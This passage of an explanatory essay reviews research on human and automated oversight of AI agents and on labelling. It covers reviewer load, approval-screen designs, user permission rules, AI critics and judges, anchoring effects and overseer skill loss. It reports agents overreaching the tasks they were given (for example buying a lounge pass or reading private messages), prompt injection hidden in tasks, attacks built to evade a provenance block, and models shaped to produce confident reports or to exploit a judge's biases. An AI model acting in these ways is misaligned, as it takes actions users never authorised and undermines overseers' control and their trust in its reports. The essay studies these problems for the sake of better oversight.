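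This happens because, in the formula, every safe action that reaches the reviewer adds to the load and makes the reviewer judge later dangerous actions less reliably. Beyond a certain point, this loss outweighs the benefit of showing the reviewer the few dangerous actions that the filter would have missed. If reliability didn't fall with load, the reviewer in this model would catch everything, and full escalation would always be safest. Turan states that the result follows from the assumed curve and is not a finding about real people.

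The result also depends on the order in which requests arrive. In this model, a reviewer who could take the riskiest actions first would never do worse by reviewing more, because the extra actions would come last and couldn't affect earlier decisions. The reviewer would still catch 20% of any dangerous actions among them, so escalating everything would be at least as safe as escalating 64%. Someone checking a day's finished chatbot answers could sort them by risk, but an agent usually needs an answer to each request before it can continue.

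Turan assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, which is far too generous. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Their performance got worse later, which suggests that load may matter, but this doesn't support Turan's curve or the figure of 64%.

The data are also limited, because Turan alone labelled all 125 actions. To see how much others might disagree, Turan had a language model label them as three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Agreement was moderate (kappa 0.52), and the characters' majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time. That suggests the labels are debatable, but one language model playing three characters can't show how much human reviewers would disagree. Turan's model is best used to design an experiment in which real reviewers see different numbers of requests, and Turan calls for such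 a study.

### Choosing what annotators label

Developers face a similar choice when they collect training data, because they can have people label only some of it. In active learning, a model helps them choose the items. They train it on a small labelled set, estimate its uncertainty about the unlabelled items, and have people label the ones it would learn most from. Then they train it again and repeat.

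A common method is to pick the items the model is least sure about. If a reward model predicts that people will prefer A to B 95% of the time, one more vote on that pair will probably add little information. A vote on a pair predicted at 50% is more informative.

But a pair may be close to 50% because the answers are almost equally good, and people find such pairs hard too. In the image-caption study, annotators agreed less when the captions were closer in quality. An annotator who sees only close pairs has harder work than one who sees a random mix, and is likely to make more mistakes. By the earlier formula for random errors, a label with a 30% error rate is worth about a quarter of one with a 10% error rate. A hard item would therefore have to be about four times as informative to be as useful as an easier one, before counting any extra time it took.

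Items that are hard for a model aren't always hard for people. A model may be uncertain about a beekeeping question because its training data included few like it, while an annotator finds the question easy. Developers can look for such items by choosing ones that differ from the existing data as well as ones the model is uncertain about. A few easy items would also make an annotator's day less demanding, and those with known answers can double as quality checks.

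In the master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) proposes choosing the annotator as well as the item. Mortágua notes that traditional active learning assumes a single annotator who is always available and always right, and that every label costs the same. In the proposed method, a recommendation system ranks the available annotators using their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, along with information about the item, and the item goes to the person ranked highest.

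Mortágua tested this with simulated annotators on five datasets, including handwritten digits and passenger records from the Titanic. The annotators' moods varied through the day according to whether they were, for example, morning or evening people, and fatigue made them less accurate. Taking mood and fatigue into account led to fewer labelling errors than ignoring them. The trained models also became more accurate, but by less.

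Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because mood and fatigue caused errors in the simulation and the system had access to both. With real annotators, an employer would have to ask people how they felt or monitor them. If tired annotators got less work, people paid by the task would have a reason to say they were fresh. A simpler approach would be to give everyone the harder items soon after the warm-up and the easier ones late in the shift, which requires no information about mood.

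### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence that software can choose where people should look comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to a version that used AI.

The AI gave each examination in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) added two years of follow-up.

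| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

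Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. An important check is therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

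The 44% reduction is in readings, not hours. Springer Medicine's report on the trial's interim results quotes the researchers as saying they didn't measure the time saved. They assumed a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, the 48,444 readings avoided in the full trial would have taken about 970 hours. The true saving would be smaller if radiologists spent longer on examinations with a high score or with marks from the software.

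The score identified the women at highest risk. In the interim results, radiologists found 72.3 cancers per 1,000 women with a score of 10, more than ten times the average. They may have looked harder at those images because they could see the score. The trial can't separate the effect of closer attention from the benefit of a second reader or the software's marks, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using the score to assign readers.

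### What agent oversight lacks

In the MASAI trial, AI reduced the number of human readers from two to one for most women, but every mammogram still had at least one. Filters for AI agents usually reduce the number of human reviewers from one to none, so no person can catch the filter's mistakes. MASAI supports using software to decide who gets a second check, but it provides much less evidence for using software to remove the only check.

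Screening results can also be checked fairly reliably. Biopsies show whether a suspicious area is cancer, and follow-up finds many of the cancers that radiologists missed. By contrast, someone who lets an agent copy a file may never learn that the copying leaked data, and reviewers may disagree about whether the action was dangerous. Without reliable data on outcomes, a developer can't measure how many dangerous actions fall below a threshold.

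The developers of the screening software trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Those examinations were similar to the ones it would later screen, because mammograms change little from year to year. Agents' actions, however, change with each new model and tool. Unlike a tumour, a harmful command can also be disguised by an attacker to get a low score.

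The trial's radiologists were specialists whose job at that moment was to read images, and the women weren't waiting in the room for the results. People who approve agents' requests are often trying to finish something else, and the agent can't continue until they answer.

Developers could run a comparable trial for agents by randomly assigning sessions to full or selective review, planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in both, and counting how many got through. The count would have to include commands that the filter let through without human review, or selective review would look better than it was. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, no group saw only the requests a filter had picked out.

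### Graduated autonomy

Researchers, AI companies and public bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety, and they also set out a shared position on overseeing agents, known as graduated autonomy. They accept that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. Instead, people should make decisions at planned points, and the amount of oversight should depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. The central principle is that agents should earn autonomy rather than receive it by default, so an agent that proves reliable can work with fewer approvals.

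Under this approach, people can oversee an agent by approving single actions, watching it work and stepping in when necessary, reviewing finished actions in batches, or having other AI systems help them. Developers are supposed to build these options and use performance data to decide when to relax approvals, while the organisation using the agent chooses the mix. Singapore's own guidance suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has ruled off limits.

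OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, had a simple version of such levels. It asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Reversibility is a practical test because it is often easier to judge than risk. A filter may not be able to determine whether a change to a document is good, but it can check whether the system keeps the old version. If it does, a reviewer can look at the change later and undo it if necessary. A sent email can't be taken back, so a person should check it first, even when the agent has an excellent record.

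It is hard to decide when to give an agent more freedom. As with audit samples, a clean record is weak evidence if reviewers miss most dangerous actions or if the developer has since updated the model. Requiring fewer approvals also gives reviewers fewer chances to notice that the agent has become less reliable, so they would have to keep randomly checking the actions that no longer need approval. A record covers only one kind of work, so thousands of harmless edits don't show that an agent can handle payments.

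## Helping reviewers judge, and replacing them with AI judges

When an agent does ask for approval, the reviewer can judge only from what is on the screen. Hossain and colleagues used their four approval screens to test how much this matters. Each of the 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of the screens, for a total of 960.

The bare screen briefly described the action. A more detailed one added specifics such as the exact file and recipient. The log screen added the user's original instruction and a record of everything the agent had done, in order. The consequence screen had the same facts as the log screen but arranged them around what the action would do. In the invoice case, it quoted the user's restriction and, just above the buttons, stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind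 that statement but had to work out for themselves that the action broke the instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

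Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. Rearranging it probably helped too, but that is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Decisions took about five seconds less with the consequence screen than with the log, but it was nearly as tiring.

People also refused more safe requests as the screens got fuller, so some of the gain could just be caution. Pooling the decisions for each screen gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the bare screen and 1.8 for the consequence screen, so people also got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Still, when unsafe requests are rare, most of the extra refusals would be of safe requests. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, they would stop about three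 more unsafe requests with the consequence screen than with the bare screen, and refuse 58 more safe ones.

The consequence screen, the best of the screens, failed most clearly when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with it and 7 of 30 with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. The study also used only correct consequence statements. In a real product, software has to generate them, and a confidently worded but wrong statement could mislead a reviewer who would have been suspicious of the raw log. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

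### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to help reviewers is to let them decide what an agent may do before it starts, when no action is waiting for their approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent sorted their email, got them to the airport and wrapped up a trip. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

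One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and passing the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group wrote standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time, including writing rules |
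| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users decide every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 142 s |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 120 s |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 s |

The rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40% but gave the weakest protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap was statistically reliable with the first group but not with the second.

People mostly chose not to decide in advance, setting 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group were permitted by an "allow" rule. When the agent asked, people approved two-thirds of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action separately.

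It isn't clear why people with rules were so much more agreeable. Some of the wariest had chosen "never" and so dropped out of the comparison, but that can't fully explain it, because more overreach got through in this group even counting the actions that "never" blocked. Perhaps people who had asked to be consulted saw being consulted as the safeguard. They reported feeling as much in control as everyone else.

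The rules also fitted the tasks badly. Choosing "never" for spending would have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride the person had requested, while choosing "allow" would have let it buy the lounge pass as well. But people avoided firm rules even where these would have blocked nothing they wanted. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for reading private information, although both actions in that category were overreach.

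People in this experiment approved most of the overreach only in the group with rules, although *Let the Agent Do It?* mentions the result without that qualification. Across all three groups, people approved 371 of 791 overreaching actions, or 47%, and some of those approvals were surely sincere. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind.

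In the group with the model's help, filtering raised the share of overreach in the prompts from 39% to 70%. That should have made people more suspicious, yet they blocked slightly less of it than people who saw everything. This is one small study of mostly mild overreach, but it provides no evidence that people judge much better once software has removed the routine requests.

### AI critiques

Annotators can get help with the judging itself. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on faults in another model's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors created reliable test cases by inserting subtle bugs into model-written code and recording what they had done. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed code with and without the model's help. Writing one critique took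 a median of about 50 minutes, or roughly $17 of labour at $20 an hour.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless".

The model's weakness was inventing bugs. When contractors started from a critique that the model had already filled in, the pair caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mainly filtered out the model's false alarms. This filtering is useful, but it doesn't catch bugs that the model missed.

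Later studies show that even the filtering can be hard. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with the help of an AI judge whose output contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They revised only 17% of their own ratings after seeing correct output and 21% after seeing a planted error, which limited both the good and the harm the AI judge could do.

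A very small trial points to the opposite risk. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. All four found this easier than writing a full review, and they gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, working separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, would produce this kind of difference, but with four people and one paper, so could chance.

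### Labels that a model fills in first

Anchoring matters most when a model suggests the label and a person only has to confirm it, a practice known as pre-annotation. Beck (2025) examined pre-annotation in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis of five studies. The thesis reports large potential savings from combining human and AI labels, particularly when people take the cases the model marks as uncertain. Its last study examined how the model's suggestions affect the people who check them.

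For that study, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand and so controlled every error. How many errors people caught depended on the kind:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of people who caught it |
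| --- | --- |
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | 77% |
| Breaks a rule in the instructions | 31% |

People did well when they only had to compare two numbers and badly when they had to understand what a number meant. The instructions were at the bottom of every screen.

Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other workers and missed more errors. Beck and colleagues present this as a loss of engagement, but the group's overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Asking for corrections therefore makes a review worse if its purpose is to find errors, but not necessarily otherwise.

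A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. The second result is mild evidence against the idea that people quickly learn to trust a system with a good record, though three suggestions are very few compared with months of using a reliable agent. Attitudes mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

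The emissions task had right answers, but suggestions can have a stronger influence when a task requires interpretation. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which themes came up. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if three of them chose it.

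Crowd annotators who couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels chose 40% of them. When annotators could see the suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which would change the conclusions of anyone studying why people got vaccinated.

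GPT-4's suggestions did not save annotators time. They spent 54 seconds an item without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the increase came from an extra question about whether the suggestions had helped. With suggestions, annotators felt more confident and agreed more often. All five chose the same labels 38% of the time when the software had highlighted the suggestions in advance, compared with 8% without help. A manager who judged quality by agreement between annotators would have concluded that it had improved.

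The simplest remedy is to have annotators make their own judgement before seeing the model's label, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026). The labels were still useful there because they helped annotators find examples they had overlooked. This order saves no time, since annotators do the whole job before they see the label.

### AI judges

If reviewers mostly confirm what a model suggests, a developer may reasonably ask whether they are needed. An AI judge does the whole task instead. Usually, a language model reads a prompt, two answers and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning and picks the better answer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale example, a model chose between answers according to written principles, and its choices were used instead of human preferences to train a reward model.

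At Lambert's 2026 prices, 100,000 comparisons cost less than $1,000 from an AI judge and between $100,000 and more than $1 million from people. The judge also finishes the same day and doesn't get tired.

How often AI judges agree with people depends on the task. OpenAI's automated grader for professional work agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. Yan used a model to classify 120 software tools by what they do, and its main label matched the consensus of three people 96% of the time. These results are encouraging for a judge that costs a hundredth as much, but both are averages, which can hide cases where the judge is nearly useless.

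Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, ran into this problem when they needed preferences between short AI-generated videos with sound. They tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 easy pairs, in which one clip was clearly better, and it made the same choice as people 80% of the time. On 200 hard pairs, in which the same video model made both clips from the same prompt, agreement fell to 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

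So the researchers used Gemini to label only the easy pairs and had people label all 9,146 hard ones. Annotators chose the better clip in each pair and marked their reasons, such as the sound matching the picture. Gemini then wrote full explanations, and the researchers kept the 4,436 that agreed with the annotators' choices and reasons.

A smaller model trained on this material matched people's choices on 66% of new hard pairs, up from 55% before training. That is still not high, partly, it must be, because people disagree about near ties. But the improvement means the human choices contained a real pattern that Gemini had not picked up. Huang and colleagues also used the trained judge to improve a video generator. When 20 viewers compared clips from the improved generator, the original and a version trained on automatic measurements, they preferred the improved generator's clips 62% of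 the time.

Price alone wouldn't have justified the human labels. If we treat the human choice as right, a judge with 60% agreement is wrong 40% of the time, and by the earlier formula for random errors, 25 of its labels are worth one perfect label. At under a cent each, those 25 labels cost less than 25 cents, still less than one person's judgement.

However, the formula covers only random errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences have little noise but a lot of bias. For instance, models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. A new model trained on a million cheap labels with the same bias will learn that bias consistently. Human labels have shared biases too, such as a preference for longer answers, so the difference is one of degree.

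Lambert recommends that developers who are starting out use AI feedback first and add people as the project grows. Some research supports having people label the hard cases and a model label the rest.

It is hard to know which cases are difficult. Beck's thesis found a model's stated uncertainty useful for this, but Yan found it less useful. In a simulation of users' "never" rules, the tool classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier had high confidence in most of its misses.

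### Checking the judge

A developer has to compare an AI judge with people to know how far to trust it, but this takes far fewer labels than training does. If the judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, around 700 comparisons are enough to measure that rate to within three percentage points. Even if three people label each comparison, that is about 2,100 labels, or 2% of a 100,000-comparison project.

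Those few labels have to be accurate, since any mistake in them makes the AI judge look better or worse than it is. Several people should label each item, because the AI judge's score means little unless you know how often people agree with each other. The sample should also include plenty of hard cases. If nine in ten pairs were easy, Gemini's agreement in the video study would average 78%, which would hide its 60% agreement on hard pairs.

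The order of items should vary between annotators as well. In another study in Beck's thesis, annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. If everyone saw the items in the same order, a judge with a constant standard would seem too strict on the later ones.

Above all, the annotators must not see the judge's answers. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's theme labels with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The second score was higher only because the suggestions had moved people's labels towards the model's.

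A second model can't replace the people either. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unaided people, so the two models' labels agreed with each other more than either set agreed with the humans'. Both models are old and current ones may match people better, but the circularity would be the same with any model.

The comparison also goes out of date. A new version of the judge may have different biases, and a new version of the model under evaluation may produce answers that exploit the current judge's biases. Developers therefore need to collect a modest number of careful human labels indefinitely.

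### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", so even if a few people are kept for difficult judgements, they won't stay good at them.

They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automatic system handles, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency when the system needs help. They argue that agents make this worse because the same person has to get a job done and supervise the agent doing it, with far more text than anyone can follow. People come to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Newcomers who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill to check it.

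They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the next model's reports will sound more confident and be easier to skim, and people will check them even less.

This account is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no experiment. Some of the paper's evidence comes from studies of rather different activities, including an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Loss of skill also isn't needed to explain the failures that researchers have measured so far. Anthropic's testers, for example, missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, probably because they didn't read them. Loss of skill would build up over months or years, and finding it would require testing the same reviewers repeatedly over that time.

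Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of supports. The evidence for the main ones is uneven:

| Support | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Regular practice without AI | A proposal, with no trial among people who review agents |
| Rotation between tasks | Variety helped in some laboratory monitoring tasks, but a new task brings a warm-up period |
| Enforced breaks | Short pauses helped people watching a clock, while results from breast screening are mixed |
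| Separate roles, so that reviewers gain nothing from approving | A proposal, with no controlled comparison |
| Planted errors | They measure detection well, but in simulated screening they also nearly tripled false alarms |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions found less overreliance, though users may like it less |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | New in this paper and untested |

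The argument most directly supports having reviewers practise without AI, but one day a fortnight would take up a tenth of their working time. Separating the roles means paying a second person, who also knows less about the project. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people who know that their reading time counts can leave a page open without reading it.

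They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and only long-term measurements could show whether they can.

### The case for removing routine approvals

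A more radical response is to stop asking people for approval. If they approve nearly everything, each further prompt takes time and attention and adds little safety. Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the planted commands, and adding the testers' decisions barely raised the total. Approving an action without reading it can also do harm, because it looks as if someone has taken responsibility for the action.

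Hossain and colleagues provide some independent support. The software behind their consequence screen traces where each file came from and can block an action without consulting anyone. They ran two small open models through tasks that contained hidden malicious instructions. For one agent, harmful actions went ahead in 43.3% of runs without the block and 5.0% with it. With the block, the agent finished 100 of 120 harmless tasks, compared with 104 without it.

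With the block on, 6 of the 58 harmful actions this agent attempted (about 10%) got through. Volunteers with the best screen approved 24% of unsafe requests. The comparison is rough because the cases differed, but the software also interfered with fewer harmless actions than the volunteers did.

It had favourable conditions, however, including a complete record of the agent's actions. When parts of the record were missing, it blocked so much that the agent finished only 77% of the harmless tasks. Attacks designed to get around it raised the number of harmful actions from 6 to 12 in 120 runs. An automatic check also needs information about what the user wants. It can detect that a file contains data the user said not to send, but it can't determine whether a particular traveller would like $12 of insurance.

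The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Their list includes limits within which an agent may act freely and batch reviews of finished work. Yan suggests that actions that can be undone should go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. Nobody in that experiment tried this, and a user who has stopped reading prompts might well ignore a countdown too.

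The remaining disagreement is about how much a person must see to stay competent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people only the cases in which the software lacks the evidence to decide. In their tests, these were 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, a reviewer would see about 17 requests per 1,000. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take less than an hour and a half. But only about half of these batches of 17 would contain a harmful request, so the reviewer would still be looking for something rare, and would know much less about the rest of the agent's work.
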